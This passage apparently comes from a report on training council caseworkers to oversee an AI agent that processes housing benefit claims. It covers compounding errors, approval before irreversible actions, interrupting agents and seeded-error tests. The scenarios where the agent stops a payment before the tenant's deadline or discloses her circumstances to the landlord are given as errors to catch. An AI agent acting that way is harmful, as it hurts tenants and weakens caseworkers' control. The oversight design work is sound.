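Some AI systems, called agents, carry out tasks themselves. Suppose the council replaces its model with an agent that reads the file, writes to the tenant for missing documents, updates the record, and stops or releases the payment. Gaube and colleagues list systems that act across several steps as a new challenge for oversight, because greater agency can lead to new kinds of anomaly. Most of the experiments on training concern single recommendations, so they offer only indirect guidance on overseeing agents.

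An action can be wrong even when the agent has judged the claim correctly. The agent might stop a payment before the tenant's deadline for sending documents, or disclose her circumstances in a letter to the landlord. The caseworker therefore has to learn what the agent is allowed to do, as well as where it tends to fail. The council would also need new test data, because its validation files record whether the details on a claim were right but not whether each letter and payment was appropriate.

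Errors accumulate over several steps. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, about 18% of cases will contain at least one wrong step. In practice, one mistake often causes others. If the agent misreads a payslip, its letter, its entry in the record and its decision on the payment may be consistent with one another but all wrong. The caseworker has to check them against the payslip itself, not the agent's summary of it.

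Asking her to approve every step would give her ten times as many decisions and encourage her to approve them out of habit. It seems better to require approval before actions that are harmful or hard to undo, such as stopping a payment, and to review a sample of the rest afterwards. Training should include interrupting the agent halfway through a task and finding out what it has already done, because overriding its final decision does not recall a letter it sent an hour earlier.

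Trainers should seed an agent's errors in a copy of the system that cannot send letters or payments. The wrong action should come early in some test cases and late in others, because a caseworker who reads only the final step would miss an early mistake. The results should show whether the caseworker noticed the error, stopped the agent in time and corrected what it had already done. They should also show how often she interrupted an agent that was working properly.
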